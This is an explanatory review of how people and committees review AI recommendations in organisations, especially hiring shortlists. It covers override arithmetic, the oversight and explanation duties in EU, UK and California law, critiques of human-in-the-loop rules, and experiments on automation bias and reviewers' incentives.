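# Human review of AI recommendations in organisations, and what stated reasons and sources do for it

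## What it means to review an AI recommendation

Many organisations now let an AI tool propose a decision and ask a person or committee to approve it. An AI recommendation is a decision, ranking or conclusion that such a tool proposes and that people may accept or reject. The reviewer is the person or group with the formal power to accept, change or reject it. Hiring is a common setting. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management that put the share of United States organisations using AI for personnel tasks at 26% in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

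### One shortlist, from the tool to the panel

Suppose a tool ranks 200 applicants for a post, a hiring manager treats the top ten as a shortlist, and a panel approves the list for interview. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this alone can lower their scores.

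Before the tool scores anyone, someone could question whether the job requirements are sensible or whether the earlier applicants resemble the people this post needs. The manager could object to a single score. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the manager has a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad audio, and is free to ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. The panel could object to the list, but it normally sees only the names on it. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes candidate screening in which only a fixed number of top-ranked candidates move on. If that number is ten, the panel can't consider a good applicant in eleventh place unless someone goes back to the full ranking. A technician who compares scores across groups of applicants might notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single file, and a compliance officer could have the tool switched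 off.

Any of these people might also keep quiet. Employee silence means withholding a doubt or a known problem from people who could act on it, as when a panel member suspects the audio but lets the list pass. One possible counter is a devil's advocate, a person or tool assigned to argue against the favoured option whatever its merits. Adding reviewers is not a sure fix. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles in their hiring case, they found a risk that it would become unclear which of two formally designated overseers was responsible.

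### Authority to decide and influence over the outcome

An automated decision takes effect without anyone's approval. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter that removes messages from an inbox. A recommendation needs someone to adopt it. Writers on oversight often say that a human is "in the loop" when a person takes part in every decision, and "on the loop" when a person watches and steps in as needed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) applies this distinction to recruiting. The shortlisting process involves both a recommendation and something close to an automated decision. The manager is in the loop for the ten applicants whose files he or she reads, and the ranking is a recommendation for them, but it works much like an automated decision for the 190 whose files nobody opens.

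The panel has formal authority over the shortlist, but it has real influence only if its doubts could change who gets an interview. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a choice that makes no relevant difference a "pseudo-option". Its examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. The paper sets a fairly low bar for a tool that assesses university applications, where it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider.

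The tool, by contrast, has no authority but may have a great deal of influence. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) studies this mathematically, with an algorithm that can only recommend and a human judge who may be biased. Under some conditions, the recommendations alone are enough to produce the ideal decisions. When the judge's and the algorithm's objectives differ too much, the algorithm loses its influence, because in the only stable outcome it sends the same recommendation in every case. The model assumes that the algorithm has all the information the judge has, which is doubtful for a hiring panel that knows the team the new employee would join.

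AI recommendations can also influence reviewers through automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. A manager would make an omission error by never looking at a garbled transcript because no warning appeared, and a commission error by inviting someone with a high score whose recorded answers were plainly poor.

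### A current definition of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its outputs, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so a signature on the shortlist is not enough by itself.

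Under the framework, monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with others who share the task. The intervention must also be feasible without taking too much time or effort. A panel that never sees the audio warnings lacks the information it needs to monitor, however conscientious its members are. A manager with an hour to spare cannot feasibly reassess 190 applicants.

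These conditions build on Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight often needs several layers. The manager corrects individual scores in real time, technicians look for faults across many cases, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts.

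The framework is a conceptual proposal from a 2025 research seminar. The researchers who proposed it filled in their own template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that doing so exposed unclear roles and dependencies. This is some evidence that the template is usable, but not that organisations which adopt it catch more errors.

### The four possible results

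When there are two options, such as inviting an applicant or not, a review has four possible outcomes, because the AI's recommendation can be right or wrong and the reviewer can follow or override it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses these outcomes to separate how often people follow an AI from how good their decisions are.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
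|---|---|---|
| **AI recommendation is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| **AI recommendation is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision (correct override) |

An override is a decision that departs from the AI recommendation, and it counts as correct if the recommendation was wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject.

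Papers use these words in different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues also apply them to overall acceptance rates, so a reviewer who accepts 95% of the recommendations from a tool that is right 90% of the time over-relies on it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. On that view, accepting a wrong recommendation is not over-reliance if the person would have done just as badly without it.

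*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure of overreliance, counting only cases where a person first answered correctly, then switched after seeing wrong advice. Without that first answer, an acceptance in a workplace log looks the same whether the manager had already reached the tool's conclusion or never looked. Asking for a first answer also changes the work, because it is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think before they can rely on the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues caution that people may cling to their first guess.

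### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 900 are right. Reviewer A corrects 40 of the 100 errors but also overrides 45 right recommendations. Reviewer B overrides only 10 recommendations, all of them wrong.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 900 | 855 | 900 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 45 | 0 |
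| Wrong recommendations accepted | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| **Right decisions** | **900** | **895** | **910** |
| Override rate | 0% | 8.5% | 1% |

With two options, the arithmetic reduces to one line:

right decisions = right recommendations + correct overrides − wrong overrides

For reviewer A that is 900 + 40 − 45 = 895 right decisions, slightly fewer than the 900 without review. A still shows real skill, overriding 40% of the wrong recommendations and only 5% of the right ones. Someone who picked 85 recommendations to override at random would end up with about 832 right decisions. A's review lowers the total because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, and 5% of 900 is more than 40% of 100. As the tool gets more accurate, a reviewer has to be more selective to improve on it.

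The override rate cannot show any of this. By the limits that Schoeffer and colleagues derive, 85 overrides can result in anywhere from 815 to 985 right decisions, depending on which recommendations the reviewer overrides. Ten overrides can result in 890 to 910. The rate is conclusive only at the extreme. If a tool is 90% accurate, overriding more than 20% of its output always does harm, because only 10% of the output is wrong and more than half of the overrides must therefore replace right recommendations. Reviewer B's 99% acceptance rate would look like rubber-stamping to an auditor, but Reviewer B gets the better result in this example.

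Which reviewer is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a wrong override. Reviewer B lets 90 of the 100 errors through, so A's pattern does less harm overall if a missed error is more than one and a half times as harmful as a wrong override. The example also assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a right decision. This may not hold for a ranking, where a manager can replace one bad candidate with another.

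Final accuracy can also mislead. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that it can rise because people have become better at telling good advice from bad, or merely because they follow a fairly accurate tool more often. In their experiment, 240 participants judged used-car prices with AI advice. Participants followed the advice more when the display showed that the tool's photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged for the tool to be right 75% of the time whether the two agreed or not. Judging review properly therefore requires all four counts, and these require knowing which recommendations were right. An organisation may never learn whether a recommendation about an applicant was right if nobody interviewed that applicant.

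### Three kinds of stated reasoning

Organisations often respond to doubts about review by asking for reasons. Stated reasoning means the reasons put into words for a recommendation or decision. The phrase covers three things.

An AI rationale is the text that states reasons for a tool's recommendation, such as "limited evidence of communication skills". Its main use is to help the manager find errors during the review. It should therefore be a faithful rationale, meaning that it names the factors that actually produced the recommendation. If bad audio lowered the score, a fluent remark about communication skills would draw the manager's attention away from the audio problem.

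A source is a document or record cited in support of a claim, which a reader can open and check. Here it could be the applicant's recording. Playing it would expose the bad transcript whatever rationale the AI gave, and an auditor could still play it a year later. Some experimental evidence supports showing sources separately from the AI's own conclusion. In the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people only the evidence, next to search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's judgment was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. No other form of help in the experiment had both effects. The comparison covers only cases in which the AI had low confidence, so the result may not apply to recommendations that a tool presents as certain.

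A written justification records a human reviewer's reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation. Gaube and colleagues require one in their template for accountability and audit. It might also improve the decision itself. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly. But a reviewer can paste in the AI's rationale, and then the record shows who approved the recommendation without showing that anyone checked it.

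Assigning responsibility in this way is fair only if the reviewer had a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study of oversight that used a drone crash scenario. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A signed justification from a panel that could not have changed the list would put the blame on people with little control over the result.

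### Kinds of evidence

Legal texts establish what reviewers must do, but not whether they do it or whether it helps. Experiments on individuals can fill in all four cells of the table because the researcher knows the right answers, but judging used-car prices online differs from rejecting a colleague's preferred candidate. Group experiments can test what makes people speak up, while surveys on silence depend on what people are willing to report. Records from organisations cover real decisions but often lack the right answers or a fair comparison. For example, Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 service-sector firms and found worse average hires where managers made more exceptions to a job test, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that such studies do not establish that less human discretion is always preferable. Fieldwork and workshops can explain behaviour, whereas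 logs only show how often it occurs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating, but four small workshops cannot show how common that reaction is. Case reports can trace how one error got past each person who might have stopped it, but they cannot show how often this happens, because errors that reviewers quietly catch are not reported.

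## What laws and official guidance require of reviewers

Several laws now require a person to be involved at some point in an AI-assisted decision, but they differ on what that person has to do. The rules below require an organisation to have a reviewer, to give a reason, or both. None of them clearly requires the organisation to have someone check the reason.

### Oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

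Most duties in the EU AI Act concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. One group of these, listed in Annex III, covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and would normally include a tool that ranks 200 job applicants. Another group is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

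The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, mainly concerns design. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse its recommendations. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations.

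Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to do these things, but it does not oblige a hiring panel, for example, to play an applicant's recording before approving a shortlist. The clause on automation bias is weaker still, since a reviewer can know about the bias and have no time to resist it. The deployer also largely controls workload and deadlines, while Article 14 addresses the design of the system.

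The article is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the double check disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements are fairly close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, although the article does not mention time. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. An auditor could use the logs to see what the tool recommended,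 but the logs need not show why the panel agreed, because the article doesn't require a written justification.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system other than one for critical infrastructure, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision. But the explanation comes after the decision, and nobody has to confirm that it gives the actual reasons for the decision.

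### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of this. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

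Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not change its start date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation formally applies already, but it may have little practical effect yet. Under the amended transitional rule, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts an employer from Articles 14, 26 and 86 if it bought a ranking tool in 2026 and never had it redesigned, though a court might read the rule more narrowly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

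The Omnibus also softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change the stricter requirement in Article 26 that overseers have the necessary competence and training.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

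Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human signature took a decision outside Article 22, organisations could avoid the rule by having someone sign without reviewing the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

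The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells that score to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how it had calculated hers. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the score came about and the agency would not have to explain it.

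If a recruitment firm sells scores and the hiring panel almost always follows them, the scoring could therefore count as the decision under Article 22, even though the panel has formal authority over the shortlist. The ruling concerned a score passed to another company, so it is less certain to apply to a tool that an employer runs itself. The Court also did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". The override rate would be natural evidence on that point, but a low rate, like Reviewer B's, can also come from good review.

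The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, concerned what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in this position to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. A complex formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

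The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful rationale. A court or regulator can test the explanation if someone complains, but nobody has to test it before the decision takes effect. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 of the AI Act may add little in practice because the older GDPR right already provides much of the same protection. Article 86 does add something when a human took a real part in the decision, since the GDPR's duty to explain the logic is tied to automated decisions.

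The 2026 Omnibus did not amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate package in November 2025.

### The United Kingdom and California

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act allows significant automated decisions more freely than the GDPR does, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People are entitled to information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

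Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had published guidance on AI and data protection that explains what meaningful involvement requires. Reviewers should not apply recommendations routinely. They must have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against the tool, and should weigh the recommendation alongside all the available data and other relevant factors. Of these texts, this one comes closest to describing how a person should review. It is only guidance, though, and it leaves organisations with an awkward incentive to persuade the regulator that their reviewers are meaningfully involved, because they then no longer owe people the safeguards for automated decisions.

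California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, at the end of its 2026 session. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), employers could not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they relied primarily on one, they would owe the worker human review, a notice and access to data. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) describes the reviewer's task as reviewing and corroborating the decision. This is a stronger demand than the AI Act's, because reading the system's output is not enough to corroborate a decision. However, employers could evade the requirements that depend on the word "primarily" by calling the tool one factor among several.

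SB 947 was still awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision when CDF Labor Law wrote about it on 3 September 2026. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that he had rejected an earlier version, SB 7, as overly broad, so his approval was not assured.

| Rule | Status | Reviewer required? | Reason required? | Must someone check the reason? |
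|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | The system must make oversight possible; two people for biometric matches | No | No; the two people check the match itself |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally since August 2026 | No | Yes, on request | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force | On request, after most permitted automated decisions | Yes, on request | Only if a regulator or court takes up the case |
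| UK Act of 2025 | In force since February 2026 | On request, after an automated decision | Information about the decision | No |
| California SB 947 | Passed; with the governor in early September 2026 | Yes, if the tool is the primary basis | Notice and access to data | The reviewer must corroborate the decision |

### Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In the 2022 journal version of his paper, he argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The experiments he reviews suggest that people are poor at spotting an algorithm's errors. If so, requiring a reviewer doesn't remove the danger that prompted the rule. It may even increase the danger, because an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject and point to the reviewer as the safeguard.

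The second half of his argument concerns blame. When the tool causes harm, the reviewer is closer to the harm than the people who chose, built and paid for the tool. Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares a human operator with little control, who protects the technological system by absorbing the moral and legal blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

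Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans. The public would then review and approve the agency's justification. He does not conclude that agencies should remove people from the process. His proposal shifts the burden of proof from the reviewer to the institution, although private employers have no obvious equivalent of public approval.

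Several writers restated the objection in 2026. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without showing what the human does. They trace the metaphor to remotely controlled machines, where signals travel from sensors to a controller and back. A shortlisting tool has no such circuit, and the phrase does not show when the reviewer can step in or whether doing so would matter. They advise asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not yet carried out their planned study of people who do this work.

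Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns of "procedural theater", in which reviewers are present in the workflow but time pressure and productivity targets keep them from scrutinising much. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, goes further and states that empirical studies consistently find that human oversight does not improve system performance. But Goldenfein also criticises those studies for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments, which weakens this claim.

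### What can be said for oversight rules

Some researchers accept much of the criticism of human review and specify when it could work. Sterz and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues give the conditions described earlier, and Spatola adds some that an organisation could test. It could check whether users still detect failures after long exposure to a tool that is usually right, and whether they can override the tool in practice. If reviewers fail under poor conditions, that is a reason to improve the conditions before giving up on review.

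This reply is partly right, but the laws as written are still open to Green's objection. Article 26 covers competence, training, authority and support, and a deployer could provide all four without measuring whether its reviewers catch errors. Article 14 does require that people can oversee a system "effectively". The Act would meet much of Green's demand if the delayed technical standards required testing this with real users and planted errors, but his objection would stand if they required only a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual.

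Another reply is that human review is meant to do more than catch errors, because someone has to answer for a decision and be able to reverse it. The statutes are fairer to reviewers than the "crumple zone" criticism, that they absorb the blame for a system's failures, suggests. Article 26 of the EU AI Act places its duties on the deployer, and the GDPR places them on the organisation that controls the data, not on the employee who signs. An employer can still discipline an employee who had no real choice, and the press can still name them.

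Contestability, an affected person's ability to challenge a decision, is a better defence. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge AI decisions effectively. A challenge also helps reviewers find errors. If an applicant writes that the recording kept cutting out, a panel checking 200 scores knows which file to open and what to listen for. But the applicant must first learn that a tool scored the recording, and an explanation that mentions only communication skills gives them no reason to suspect the audio.

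## Experiments on whether individual reviewers catch AI errors

A law can give a reviewer the power to reject an AI recommendation, but the reviewer still has to decide, case by case, whether to check it. Checking takes time and usually finds nothing wrong. Researchers have studied this behaviour by giving people deliberately wrong recommendations and measuring how much of the error remains in their decisions.

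### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

An illustration with invented numbers shows why a sensible person might skip a check. For the reviewer, checking pays if

chance of error × chance that a check finds it × reviewer's gain from finding it > cost of checking

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check finds 60% of the errors, and finding one is worth 200 minutes to the reviewer, perhaps because it avoids rework and embarrassment. Each check is then worth an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 200 = 6 minutes to the reviewer. If a missed error would lose the organisation 1,000 minutes, the same check is worth 30 minutes to the organisation. The reviewer therefore skips a check that takes ten minutes, even though the organisation would benefit from it.

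A reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased may still skip the check, because catching an error is worth 200 minutes to the reviewer and 1,000 to the organisation. Even a perfect check would be worth only 10 minutes to the reviewer, which is how long it takes. To make checking worthwhile for the reviewer, the organisation would have to get the check below 6 minutes or raise the reviewer's gain from a caught error above about 333 minutes. A manager who punishes overrides lowers that gain. The formula also leaves out wrong overrides, which make checking less valuable for everyone.

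Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar result more formally. In their model a person either accepts the AI's answer or works the problem out alone, which takes effort. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one incurs a penalty. A rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

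If the reward and the penalty are both 10 and the effort costs 2, the last term is 0.1. Someone who is right 80% of the time working alone would therefore accept answers from an AI that is right only 70% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance. That is a broad use of the word, because the organisation also benefits from saving effort, which can be worth a few errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) defines the problem more narrowly, as workers who bear the effort of doing a task without AI handing over more of it than their organisation would want. Hard cases make this worse. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) notes that checking often weakens under complexity and time pressure, when errors are most likely. In the formula, a hard case has a higher chance of error, but checking it also takes more effort and is less likely to find anything.

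### Easy errors, and who seems to have made them

If reviewers missed errors only because checking takes effort, they would catch errors that take seconds to find. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested something close to this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was right. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade. The teachers then gave their own grade.

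When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

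Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, describes teachers as less likely to correct the harsh AI grade. The experiment measured how far the final grades were from the fair grade, so it shows that teachers corrected the AI by less on average, but it does not give the share who left the grade unchanged.

The label had less effect than teachers' general failure to fully correct the proposed grade. That grade was three points off, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given it left nearly half of the error in place, although they had the list of right answers. In the lenient version, the average gap was 1.8 to 1.9 points, and teachers corrected AI and human grades about equally poorly. Some of this may be honest disagreement about whether each answer deserves two points.

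Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI look competent. In their statistical analysis, teachers' views of how able and how responsible the grader was account for much of the label's effect. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than for the main result. Teachers rated the grader only after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying that choice. They also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader.

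The effect appeared mainly among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, although some of these groups' estimates overlap with those for other teachers. Each teacher graded one constructed exercise in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and no student's mark depended on it. Teachers rarely have a list of which answers are right when grading real work, and Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity and time pressure could increase or decrease reliance.

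Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, asked whether it matters how an organisation describes its AI. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said that their organisation lists AI agents (software that can act on its own) on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets with built-in errors. The analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. All managers in a field received the same documents, but some were told that the drafter was an AI tool, others that it was an AI employee called ALEX-3, and others that it was a human employee called Alex.

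Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their charts. In that group, managers who read about ALEX-3 scored 16% lower at catching errors than those who read about an AI tool, or about 0.07 below the latter group's 0.44. The score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of flagged items that were errors. The managers who read about ALEX-3 were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review, and they assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

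If 23% of the analysed managers were in this group, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The researchers also couldn't choose which organisations put AI on their charts, and those that do are larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Differences in AI use, industry and company size did not produce the same pattern, but some other difference might. The descriptions also varied in more than the label, since managers had only recently started using the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not check Alex's work less.

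Some popular accounts leave out the subgroup. O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", and BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the same figure for managers in general. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that there was no general effect and gives the 16% figure for the subgroup. The study's March 2026 draft is marked as preliminary, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version with the same subgroup result.

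When another review was free, 98% of the managers in the comparison group asked for one. Only 45% did when a needless request would cost them money, which fits the private calculation well.

### Adopting an answer without checking it

Unlike the teachers and managers in these experiments, whose job was to review something, the participants in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) solved problems themselves and could consult an AI chatbot. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions determined whether the chatbot gave a right or a wrong answer.

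Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. The concept is similar to automation bias, but with more emphasis on people never forming their own judgment.

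The later experiments added time pressure, and then payment for right answers with feedback after each question. Both changed how well people did overall, but wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy. People who trusted AI more were more affected, as were those with lower scores for fluid intelligence or for enjoyment of effortful thinking.

Accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them can still be a reasonable policy. According to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), a news report on the experiments, the chatbot was wrong half the time. A gain of 25 points when it was right and a loss of 15 when it was wrong therefore average out to 5 points better than having no AI. If people relied in the same way on a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the average gain would be 21 points. The experiments therefore show that people fail to filter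 out errors, not that they would do better without the tool. The problems also had one provable answer and no consequences for anyone else, unlike most decisions that organisations review.

Hiring often has no single right answer. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. They controlled the quality of the CVs and signalled race through names and affiliations. Without AI, or with an AI that showed no racial preference, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. The participants were not filling real jobs.

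The hiring experiment suggests that reviewers would miss some discrimination even with better incentives. If two candidates are equally qualified, choosing either is defensible, so a conscientious panel could approve every shortlist for good reasons and still discriminate. Only a comparison across groups of applicants would show this pattern.

### Paying people to think for themselves

If reviewers skip checks because they gain too little from checking, an organisation could reward them for it. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and saw the AI's answer and confidence level for each one. They could accept the answer or classify the image themselves. All three groups could earn at most £1.80, but one group received a bonus for every image they classified correctly themselves, and another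 received a larger bonus only on images where the AI was less confident.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone on eligible images |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
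| AI answers accepted where the AI outperforms people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but it is much less certain that they improved decisions. The paper reports the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but the standardised effect is 0.09, which an ordinary test with 60 people per group would not distinguish from chance. The result depends on a weighting method that gives some participants more influence than others. The larger gain on images where people outperform the AI is more interesting, but it also needs replication.

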